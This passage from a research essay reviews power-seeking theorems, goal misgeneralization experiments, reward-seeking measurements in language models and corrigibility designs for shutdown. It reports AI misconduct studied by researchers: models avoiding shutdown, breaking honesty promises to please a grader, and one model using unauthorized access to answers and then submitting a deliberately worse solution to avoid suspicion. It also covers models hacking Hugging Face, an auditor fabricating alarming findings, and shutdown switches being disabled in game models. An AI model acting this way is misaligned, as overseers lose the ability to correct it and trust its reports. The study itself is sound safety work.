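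Thorstad's last objection is that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent that assigns values of 3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1 and 1 to eight states, with the 3 on shutdown, will shut itself down. If the 3 were swapped with a 1 from the room on the right, the resulting agent would go right. But that would be a different agent, and its values don't affect what the first agent does. The permutations matter only if training could easily have produced that other agent.

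Thorstad compares this to the choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Someone might value helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean the first person is decent by luck. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three-quarters of the permutations of the values favour a crime, but the person is hardly any more dangerous.

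This is the strongest of the three objections, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipated it. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but supporting it requires evidence about developers and training.

Thorstad's optimism needs the same kind of evidence. He argues that a superintelligent system could easily learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. He bases his view that capable systems avoid crude mistakes about goals partly on a conversation in which GPT-4o, a language model, said it would not infect people with tumours to speed up cancer research. The conversation shows that the model could recognize a terrible plan, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do with a difficult task and access to a computer.

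### When can we rank options by power?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to identify what is right in the idea of instrumental convergence. His model agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and its utility depends only on the final outcome, not on rewards for each state. He assumes the agent maximizes expected utility, though he doubts the coherence arguments that sufficiently advanced agents must do so.

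He represents ignorance about the agent's goals with a random utility function that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes never changes how likely an assignment is, no range of assignments has zero probability, and the agent is almost certain not to value all outcomes equally. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. Tarsney's first four propositions concern different meanings of "wider":

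- If one option offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely to choose it than the other.
- If the option extends the available lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Having more of an all-purpose resource such as money might come close to this.
- If the option offers more only after we relabel the outcomes, the agent is at least as likely to choose it, but may be no more likely.
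- If the option extends the range in every direction after relabelling, the agent is again more likely to choose it, but not certain to.

Even in simple cases, an option that offers more after relabelling can fail to be the more likely choice. Suppose going up gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap A and B in the option of going up, its probabilities become (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), so going down offers the same thing plus another choice. But an agent that prefers A to B will go up and one that prefers B to A will go down, so the agent is equally likely to go either way.

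These propositions give some support to the idea that agents will want to survive. If an agent that stays alive can always do nothing, then, with a little idealization, survival leaves it with the lottery it would have had by dying and adds others. But Tarsney accepts that real choices almost always close off some possibilities while opening others, so his first two conditions will rarely hold exactly.

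His fifth proposition is that no complete ranking of options by power can work for every random agent. Suppose there are ten outcomes and two options. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12. The table gives the expected utility for two agents that assign a utility of 1 to outcomes they like and 0 to all others.

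| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes nine of the ten outcomes | 1 | 0.92 |
| Likes one of the ten outcomes | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome. The three conditions on random utility functions are consistent with nearly all agents being easy to please, and also with nearly all being hard to please. We therefore can't tell which option gives more of the kind of power that agents tend to choose without knowing more about how they get their goals.

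The ranking is clearer at the very top. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no agent that maximizes expected utility would prefer any other position. Expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining that much control. It may be of little use for predicting agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people face rivals and pursuing power requires sacrifices.

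This conclusion is more useful than the claim that agents generally tend to seek power, because it identifies when the tendency should be strong. The agent must still expect to succeed without sacrificing too much, and its goals must be roughly random. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have such goals. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. For example, if several people are ordering a pizza together and each will accept whatever anyone suggests, they all have absolute power over the toppings.

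Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also gives an agent randomly selected desires and finds weaker tendencies. The agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its present desires and that give it more choices later. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reports Gallow's conclusion that we should give no better than even odds that the agent will promote its own survival.

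Some of the disagreement may come from comparing different things. One reader of Gallow's argument pointed out that any two particular plans can be equally likely to be the better one even though nearly all the best plans share a step. In the three-outcome example, shutdown has an even chance of beating each continuing state considered separately, but continuing is optimal two times in three. Another reader objected that Gallow's agent values each possible world independently, whereas a real agent that liked one world would probably like a nearly identical one. Dreamland raises the same difficulty for counting permutations.

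### Measuring shutdown avoidance

Clark notes that researchers have measured incentives to seek power in small grid worlds, using software that Edouard Harris released in 2022. Clark considers it an open question whether the most advanced AI systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

In tests from 2025 and 2026, researchers gave language models a computer and a job to finish, and checked whether the models would interfere with being switched off or use access that nobody had given them. Some models did, but how often varied widely between models and, in some of the shutdown tests, changed sharply with the wording of the instructions.

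These results show that trained agents can avoid shutdown, which no theorem could establish. They don't confirm the theorems, because a test of one model doesn't show what most reward functions would have produced. The model might have interfered to finish its task, as the theorems would suggest, or because its training text included stories about robots that resist shutdown. It is also hard to explain the effect of the instructions' wording by counting reward functions, since the model's training rewards were the same whichever instructions it received.

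Retargetability suggests a way to tell these explanations apart. A language model takes its task from its instructions, so the instructions can serve as the setting that Turner and Tadepalli permute. Researchers could write tasks in matched pairs. The model could finish one task only by staying on, and the other only by letting itself be switched off, for instance because the task is to free the computer it is running on. A model that avoids shutdown only to finish its task should accept shutdown in the second case. If it resisted in both, the cause would have to be something the theorems leave out.

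## What do trained agents in artificial worlds establish?

The power-seeking theorems leave open which goals, if any, training gives an agent. To find out, researchers train agents and watch what they do. Most use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. Researchers don't specify a trained agent's behaviour the way Schelling specified the rule for his coins, so even a single agent can do something they never expected.

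In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The boat kept circling to hit the same few targets and never finished the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* attributes this to a badly specified reward, since circling earned more points than racing. Later experiments showed that an agent can also behave in unintended ways when its reward is specified correctly.

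### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that keep their skills in a new situation but use them to pursue something other than what their training rewarded. It calls this goal misgeneralization and distinguishes it from cases where the agent stops doing anything sensible.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, the video game in which the agent ignored a moved coin and ran to the end of the level. The agent starts on the left, dodges monsters and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generates endless new levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a few. During training the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end, but during testing it could be anywhere the agent could reach.

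The success rate alone would have hidden the failure, because an agent that ignores coins still runs into many of them on its way. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent.

Moving the coin showed that the agent wasn't looking for it. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just going right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. Their agent had two parts, an "actor" that chose moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest around the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. But the actor walked through the wall and kept going right in all 114 trials where it got that far. So the two parts had learned different substitutes for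 the coin, though nobody had designed them to.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find them anywhere. But the amount of variation an agent needs differs between tasks. In a maze game where a mouse had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the top right corner during training. The mouse kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

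In another maze, the agent earned a reward for reaching a yellow line. When later offered a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It is hard to call this a mistake, because nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. The agent misgeneralized only if its designers wanted it to seek lines, and they could have wanted this without giving it a reason to prefer lines.

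### Keys and chests

In those games, the substitute goal matched the training reward perfectly, but in a third game it was a useful step towards the reward. The agent moved around a maze with keys and chests. It opened a chest whenever it reached one while holding a key, and it was rewarded only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with the ratio reversed.

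The tested agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar game with more extreme numbers of keys and chests, which make the cause easy to see. With three keys and ten chests, every key opens a chest, so an agent that values keys for their own sake earns nearly as much as one that wants only chests, and training does very little to correct it. With ten keys and three chests, at least seven keys are worthless and collecting them wastes time.

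### What the experiments prove

These agents are counterexamples to the claim that an agent which learns to do well on a correct reward will then pursue what the reward was for. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim, and Langosco and colleagues found this failure consistently when they repeated the training with different random numbers. Unlike Schelling's coins, these agents are actual trained networks, so nobody has to judge whether such networks could exist.

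Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour, so their experiments don't prove that the agent contains a goal. An agent counts as misgeneralizing if it earns little reward and its path is more likely on the assumption that it is heading for some goal than on the assumption that it is following a fixed rule without one. They calculated that, in a small grid world, a path to the goal's former location was millions of times more likely on the first assumption. The second assumption fitted better for an agent that had memorized one route and wandered when its starting point changed. The calculation depends on which goals the researcher considers beforehand, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

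They also say they have not demonstrated mesa-optimization, in which a trained network itself searches for ways to reach an objective. The agent's tendency to go right could be little more than a reflex. And because they deliberately made the goal ambiguous in the training levels, their results don't show how often ordinary training would leave the goal ambiguous.

Thorstad accepts that goals can misgeneralize but objects that many of the examples "rely crucially on the use of very simple systems." A game-playing agent may learn to pursue keys for their own sake, but any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. He expects misgeneralization to become rarer and milder as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments.

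The experiment with 2% random coins gives his view some support. His argument from what language models can explain is weaker, because an agent may know what its developers wanted and do something else. The CoinRun experiment could not test this, because the agent had no knowledge of its developers.

### Reward-seeking in a large model

Developers train large language models using an automated program, called a grader, that scores the models' answers. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both lead to the same behaviour, just as going for the coin and going to the end of the level did during the agent's training.

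*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second possibility reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. The boat in the racing game did this without any concept of reward. A language model that decides not to cheat only because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, but it is not reward hacking.

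To tell the two possibilities apart, Højmark and colleagues needed an equivalent of moving the coin. They changed what the model believed about its grader:

1. They invented a world in which the grader prefers one harmless programming style, such as double quotation marks, and users prefer the opposite style. They also invented its mirror image, with the two preferences swapped.
2. A language model wrote thousands of documents set in each world, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents describe what people and graders prefer, and never show an AI model responding, which the trained model could simply have imitated.
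3. They trained one copy of the model on each set of documents.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy used the style that its own documents said the grader preferred, the model was siding with the grader.

The grader's and users' preferences have to conflict. In early trials the documents described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please users.

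Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party each time. They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (copies saved at different stages of training) from a run that trained for capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints favoured the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents described conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, the preferences changed comparatively little.

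The same method gave a more worrying result on a task the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor to be honest. The table shows how often the model broke its promise after reading each set of documents. The last column is calculated from those rates.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Odds of breaking the promise, first case against second |
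|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | About 2 times higher |
| Late | 87% | 9% | Roughly 70 times higher |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty lowered its rate to 9%. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate, perhaps because they all discussed honesty a good deal. The late model's honesty therefore seems to have depended much more on what it thought would earn reward than the early model's did.

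The late checkpoint sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and still sided with the grader. This counters Thorstad's suggestion that understanding a goal protects a model from pursuing the wrong one. His larger demand is for evidence of misgeneralization bad enough to lead an AI to disempower humanity, and breaking a promise in a programming test falls far short of that.

### Which traits training selects

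More varied training corrected the CoinRun agent's behaviour because some levels rewarded going to the coin but not going right. Writing a training task that separates reward-seeking from good behaviour is much harder. The reward is the grader's verdict, so a model that predicts the verdict correctly will always do well. Højmark and colleagues conclude that simply adding more kinds of task won't be enough.

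More diverse training might even backfire by making reward-seeking more likely to emerge. *Physics of RL* supports this hypothesis with a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if training is diverse enough.

A rough calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that works in that round's environment. At the start, a habit that works in only one environment has 10,000 times the weight of the general strategy of working out what the grader wants. If all 20 rounds use that environment, both weights double 20 times and the habit stays 10,000 times ahead. If the rounds are spread evenly over four environments, the habit's weight doubles only five times, while the general strategy's still doubles 20 times. The general strategy then gains a factor of 2¹⁵, or 32,768, relative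 to the habit and finishes with about three times its weight.

The calculation assumes that habits never carry over from one environment to another and that the general strategy works everywhere from the start. Neither assumption is quite true of real networks. A habit such as "do what the user asked" might also work in all four environments, and it would then grow just as fast as reward-seeking. Variety on its own favours any general strategy, whether reward-seeking or well-intentioned, and the starting weights matter a great deal when two general strategies compete.

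*Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how a model's starting point affects what training reinforces, including a rich-get-richer effect. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* combines how likely a pattern of thinking was beforehand with how far it leads to behaviour that gets it selected.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure those pressures and to test arguments that people have so far made mostly in words.

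This kind of work improves on the power-seeking theorems. Krakovna and Kramar had to assume that training picks at random among all the goals compatible with it. A model of selection replaces that assumption with two things researchers can measure, how common a trait is and how much reward it earns. Van der Weij and colleagues report verifying their framework on several training pipelines and models. But predicting a new run is harder than explaining an old one, because the pressures measured in one set of environments may change in another.

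### From a specimen to a population

A biologist who tests a drug on forty mice draws two separate conclusions. One is a statistical inference from those mice to others of the same strain. The other is an inference from mice to people, and testing four thousand mice would not make it any safer.

The o3 result has the same structure. Højmark and colleagues tested about 300 attempts in each condition, so the standard error of the 87% figure is about 2 percentage points. This error reflects how precisely they measured one checkpoint. It doesn't measure how much the figure would vary if OpenAI repeated the training run, or if another company trained a different model. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

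As part of a training course, vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, whose developers had published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too different to produce reward-seeking, or the replication may have missed a small effect. Either way, the null result counts against Meinke's claim that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Other companies' models provide some evidence for that claim, but most of it comes from their written reasoning, from attempts to find or exploit the grader, or from monitoring of their internal activity, and few people have measured different models in the same way.

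The question of whether a trained network is a better guide than an ordinary simulation is a version of an older argument about experiments. The philosopher Francesco Guala argued that the same kinds of causes operate in an experiment and its target, whereas a simulation only imitates the target's form. On this view, an economist who puts real people in an artificial market has an advantage over one who programs artificial people. Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, added that a model can surprise researchers, but an experiment can also confound them by producing something their theory can't explain. Wendy Parker replied that being made of the same stuff as the target matters only if it makes the two systems alike in the relevant respects. For example, a computer model is far more useful for forecasting tomorrow's weather than a tank of real air and water.

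Parker's reply seems right, and it explains when trained agents have an advantage. The CoinRun agent and o3 are both neural networks shaped by reward, so CoinRun can show what happens when two goals fit the same training. But the CoinRun agent has no concept of a grader, so it can't show anything about reward-seeking.

The two systems also differ greatly in scale. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with 501.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that made more than 100 million attempts at tasks during four weeks of reinforcement learning. The agent in *CoinRun* trained for 200 million time steps, each a single move in a game.

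Checking whether a small agent is a good stand-in for a large one seems circular, because it would require studying the large one, which would make the small one unnecessary. Toxicologists get around a similar problem with animals by checking only the step where the species differ. Aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. To find out which animal was the better guide to humans, toxicologists compared how the three species' livers process the poison. Mice have an enzyme that disposes of its dangerous form very efficiently, and people, like rats, have much less of that protection.

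AI researchers can do something similar because they can look inside a network. Højmark and colleagues cite tests in which Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 represented easily hackable training environments differently from others. In those tests, suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. A smaller model without such a representation would be a poor stand-in for studying reward-seeking, even if its answers looked similar.

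Researchers also use the term "model organism" for a model in which they have deliberately produced a fault. Hubinger and colleagues used theirs to find out whether deception survives safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party so that they could check a measuring method against a known answer. They also tested a model that had been through training in reward hacking. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. That is good evidence that the method can detect strong reward-seeking. A preference that arises by accident may be weaker or less consistent than a planted one, so the method could still miss it.

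Stand-ins can also predate their targets. Today's best models are the closest available stand-ins for next year's, but Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) warns that tests on them "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do." Apollo has therefore made such tests its second priority, behind studying how trends in training shape behaviour.

### When the agent recognizes the test

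A result from a small agent in an artificial world may not hold for a large agent or in the real world. An experiment on o3 in an artificial world avoids most of the first problem but not the second. External validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the experiment, requires solving both.

The CoinRun agent had only ever seen the game, so it could not distinguish a test from real use or behave better because someone was watching. A large language model trained on text about AI safety tests can guess when it is in one. Greater capability may therefore make an agent both a better example of agency and harder to study in an artificial world.

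Højmark and colleagues give examples of this. One model reasoned that it should side with users over the grader because graders would reward that. It passed the test, even though the test was meant to detect models that act on what graders reward. Another model, GPT-5.5, treated the conflict between users and grader as a test and wrote its code in the users' style. Partly for this reason, they changed the models' beliefs through training instead of describing the grader in the instructions. They searched the responses in their experiments and found no clear case of a model doubting what the training documents had taught it.

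System cards, the reports developers publish about a new model's abilities and safety, contain similar cases. Højmark and colleagues cite the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." In training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was considering a grader about 5% of the time, even where the instructions didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In tests of reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of responses and acted to satisfy a grader in 39–42%.

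These rates measure awareness of a grader, which isn't quite the same as recognizing a safety test, and they come from different methods and situations. But they show that researchers who rely on a model's written reasoning will miss some cases. An agent may also think beyond its current task. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, observed a model considering, unprompted, whether a bad action now might make similar actions more likely after further training. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals its developers would approve of. A model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended.

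Test results can be misleading in either direction if the model recognizes the test. It may behave well because it expects to be graded, or misbehave because the scenario reads like a story in which the AI is supposed to misbehave. Critics of alarming results usually have the second possibility in mind, and complain that researchers contrive situations that leave a model little choice, or keep adjusting them until it does something shocking.

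Automated testing shows how easily that can happen. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained language models to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They note that current systems of this kind often produce unrealistic investigations. When they rewarded their auditor for how concerning its findings were, it learned to manufacture alarming ones, partly by pressuring models into confessions, though no one had told it to. Like the CoinRun agent, it had learned a substitute for its intended goal.

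Results improved when a judge compared pairs of investigations and when the models the auditor examined included some with nothing to hide. Including these models is particularly useful because a test that flags every model as dangerous can't distinguish the dangerous ones from the harmless ones. Human researchers could adopt the same check by running each alarming scenario on a model they have good reason to think is harmless. The auditor's investigations also became more realistic, with its score rising from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above the 13.1 of a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6.

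Events outside the laboratory offer another check. Meinke points to an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Training had presumably never rewarded this, and Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of high reward. The incident shows that harmful behaviour during a test can affect real systems, so it can't be dismissed as role-play in an artificial world. Its cause is harder to establish. Researchers could test Meinke's explanation by recreating the situation safely, changing what the same models believe their grader rewards, and seeing whether they still attempt the break-in.

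## What is gained when both methods are applied to the shutdown problem?

Some researchers accept that many agents would have reason to avoid being switched off, and try to design one that wouldn't. They began with proofs in 2015. Some have since trained agents in small artificial worlds, and then language models, to test whether a design works.

### Setting a price on shutdown

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe an agent that acts once, observes whether its programmers press a shutdown button, and then acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

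1. shuts down if someone presses the button
2. doesn't try to prevent the press
3. doesn't try to cause the press
4. builds other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands
5. otherwise does its normal work.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to use the work function until the button is pressed and the shutdown function afterwards. Soares and colleagues prove that this fails if the payoff for shutting down is too low or too high. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the button has a 50% chance of being pressed. By giving up 1 unit of work, the agent can cut that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The table gives the agent's expected utility, subtracting the lost unit only if the button stays unpressed.

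| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With these numbers, the agent leaves the button alone for any payoff between 7.75 and 10.25. The less the agent loses by manipulation, the more this range narrows toward 10, where the agent is indifferent to the button. An agent with a payoff above the range could be as dangerous as one with a payoff below it, because it might do harm on purpose to get people to switch it off.

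Indifference doesn't meet all five requirements either, since an indifferent agent has no reason to keep its shutdown button working. Soares and colleagues also reject penalties for tampering, because the agent would look for kinds of tampering the penalty doesn't cover. They knew of no design that met all five.

### A robot that treats the switch as evidence

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot gets no separate payoff for shutdown. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch the robot off.

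Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off is worth 0. A human who knows the action's value will allow it only if it is good, so waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore prefers to leave its switch alone, rather than being indifferent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

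But if the human chooses wrongly at rate e, the good case contributes 6(1 − e) and the bad case contributes −4e, so waiting is worth 6 − 10e. The robot defers only while e is at most 0.4. If lightning operates the switch half the time, e is 0.5 and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

The limit depends on how confident the robot is. If it gives the action a probability p of being good, where p is at least a half, the same calculation shows that it defers only while e is at most 1 − p. A robot that is 99% sure will defer only to someone who errs in no more than one decision in a hundred. So the robot becomes less willing to defer as it learns what people want, unless people also become more reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the extreme case, in which a robot that is certain defers only to a perfectly rational human. They don't regard every refusal to defer as a fault,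 since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't let the child switch it off.

Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough. They imagined an agent that is sure it should maximize people's internal satisfaction and unsure only about how. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The robot in the off-switch game avoids this because its goal is the human's actual utility. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) object that giving an agent this goal seems to require solving the alignment problem first. The objection is serious because an off switch matters most when alignment has failed.

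### Changing what each player knows

Later theorists kept the game and changed its assumptions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the human and the AI see different things but still gives them the same goal. In such a game, the AI may do best by bypassing even a perfectly rational human.

Suppose, with the same odds as before, that the human can see a warning light and the robot cannot. The light comes on in every bad case, but a fault also turns it on in a third of the good ones. When it is on, the action is more likely bad than good, so the human switches the robot off. If the robot always waits, the value is 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the robot can detect the fault but can't tell the human about it, it should act without asking when the fault is present and wait otherwise. This raises the value to 6. The robot then disables its switch in a fifth of cases, and the human would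 approve each time if they knew about the fault. But an observer couldn't distinguish this robot from one that was wrong about the fault.

*Off-switching not guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions two other assumptions of the game: that the robot values the information it would get by waiting for the human, and that it trusts the human's choice to reveal what the human really prefers. The robot's choice therefore depends on the error rate it believes people have. If people err 5% of the time but the robot thinks they err 45% of the time, it expects 1.5 from waiting and 2 from acting, so it acts.

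In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends the robot a message about their preferences, and the robot uses it to estimate the human's utilities. The paper proves that if the human's rationality is limited, a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch. Uncertainty is therefore necessary in that model, but a little may not be enough, as the limit of 1 − p shows.

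These papers made the original conclusion much more precise without anyone running an agent. They could not establish whether a trained system would have the beliefs and goals that the robot has in the game.

### Thornley's theorem

In 2024 Elliott Thornley proved a more general result about agents that can affect whether someone presses their shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists the result's six assumptions. The agent's preferences between two options don't depend on what else is available, and they are transitive. If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one, and it doesn't mind shifting probability between outcomes it finds equally good. It plans by working backwards from its own later choices. It cares about the consequences of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself.

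Given these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. This result does not require specifying a utility function or payoffs, so the problem in the table above is not specific to how Soares and colleagues combined their two utility functions.

Thorstad objects to the last assumption. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI might prefer to keep running but stop when asked, either because the request is evidence that something is about to go badly wrong or because the AI cares about doing what people ask. An agent that cares about obedience isn't indifferent between tampering and not tampering after a request, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

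Thorstad supports his case with a test of thirteen language models by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. The models were solving maths problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would run a script to switch them off. The three most capable models still managed to answer further problems between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that the instruction took priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to shut down.

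Thorstad is right that the theorem alone doesn't make dangerous resistance likely, and the tests suggest that a clear request makes a large difference. But shutdown would only have kept the models in those tests from finishing a list of problems. Thornley's work is meant for cases where an agent's concern for human wishes is weaker than its developers believed, and a theorem that assumes no such concern is a reasonable place to start.

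### Preferences only between lives of equal length

The theorem doesn't rule out an agent with no preference between the pressed and unpressed outcomes, and such an agent has no reason to interfere with the button. Indifference wouldn't be enough, because an indifferent agent that collects coins would prefer the longer life as soon as it offered one more coin. A preferential gap, which Thornley had used against the coherence arguments, is a lack of preference that can persist after such an improvement.

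Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters until shutdown. The agent should prefer more coins to fewer when two trajectories end at the same time, and have no preference between trajectories that end at different times. An early version of *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* called the design the Incomplete Preferences Proposal.

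"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. This raises the worry that the agent will choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that, outside a toy world, actions rarely fix the time of shutdown and instead change its odds. He argues that a competent agent with POST preferences won't sacrifice anything to change those odds, because that would be like choosing to settle something by tossing a coin and then paying to bias the coin. The argument also requires that resisting shutdown make the agent at least slightly worse at its work.

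*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) links this approach to the off-switch game. It adds a shutdown instruction to each act in a game where the robot tries to satisfy human preferences. It also requires preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown to be independent of each other.

### Coins and a delay button

Thornley and colleagues tested whether training can produce POST preferences, using small grids with walls, coins and a button that delays shutdown. In their main example, the agent has four moves before shutdown, or eight if it steps on the button. The most valuable coin it can reach is worth 2 with four moves and 3 with eight.

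An ordinary reward would teach the agent to press the button every time. Instead, they ran the agent through the same grid 64 times in a row and reduced the reward for lengths it had already chosen often. On run i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where N is how often the agent has already chosen this length in the series, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at this length. They set λ to 0.9. If the agent chose the long version ten times running, the multiplier on run 11 would be about 0.59 for the long version and 1.69 for the short one. The agent can't remember earlier runs, so it can't simply alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length equally often at random and then collect as much as possible.

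They used two measures. Usefulness is the average fraction of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, which for two lengths runs from 0 (always the same one) to 1 (an even split). After 131,072 runs, the averages for ten agents of each kind were:

| Training reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
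| Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Reduced for repeated lengths | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The training worked, and it made the agents useful in about as many runs as ordinary training. But the "usefulness" score doesn't count what an agent loses by choosing the short version. An agent that always presses the button and plays perfectly collects 3 per run, while a perfectly neutral one averages 2.5. Thorstad points out that putting more coins behind the button can make this loss arbitrarily large. A neutral agent that plays perfectly still collects at least half of what it could when there are two possible run lengths, but it might collect only a tenth when there are ten.

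### From one grid to language models

Those agents were trained and tested in the same grid, and their policies were lookup tables. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) instead trained neural networks on 976 grids, using two standard learning algorithms, and tested them on 200 new grids. With ordinary rewards, the networks trained by the two algorithms scored 0.67 and 0.64 for usefulness, and both scored 0 for neutrality. With the new reward, both scored 0.74 for usefulness, and they scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality.

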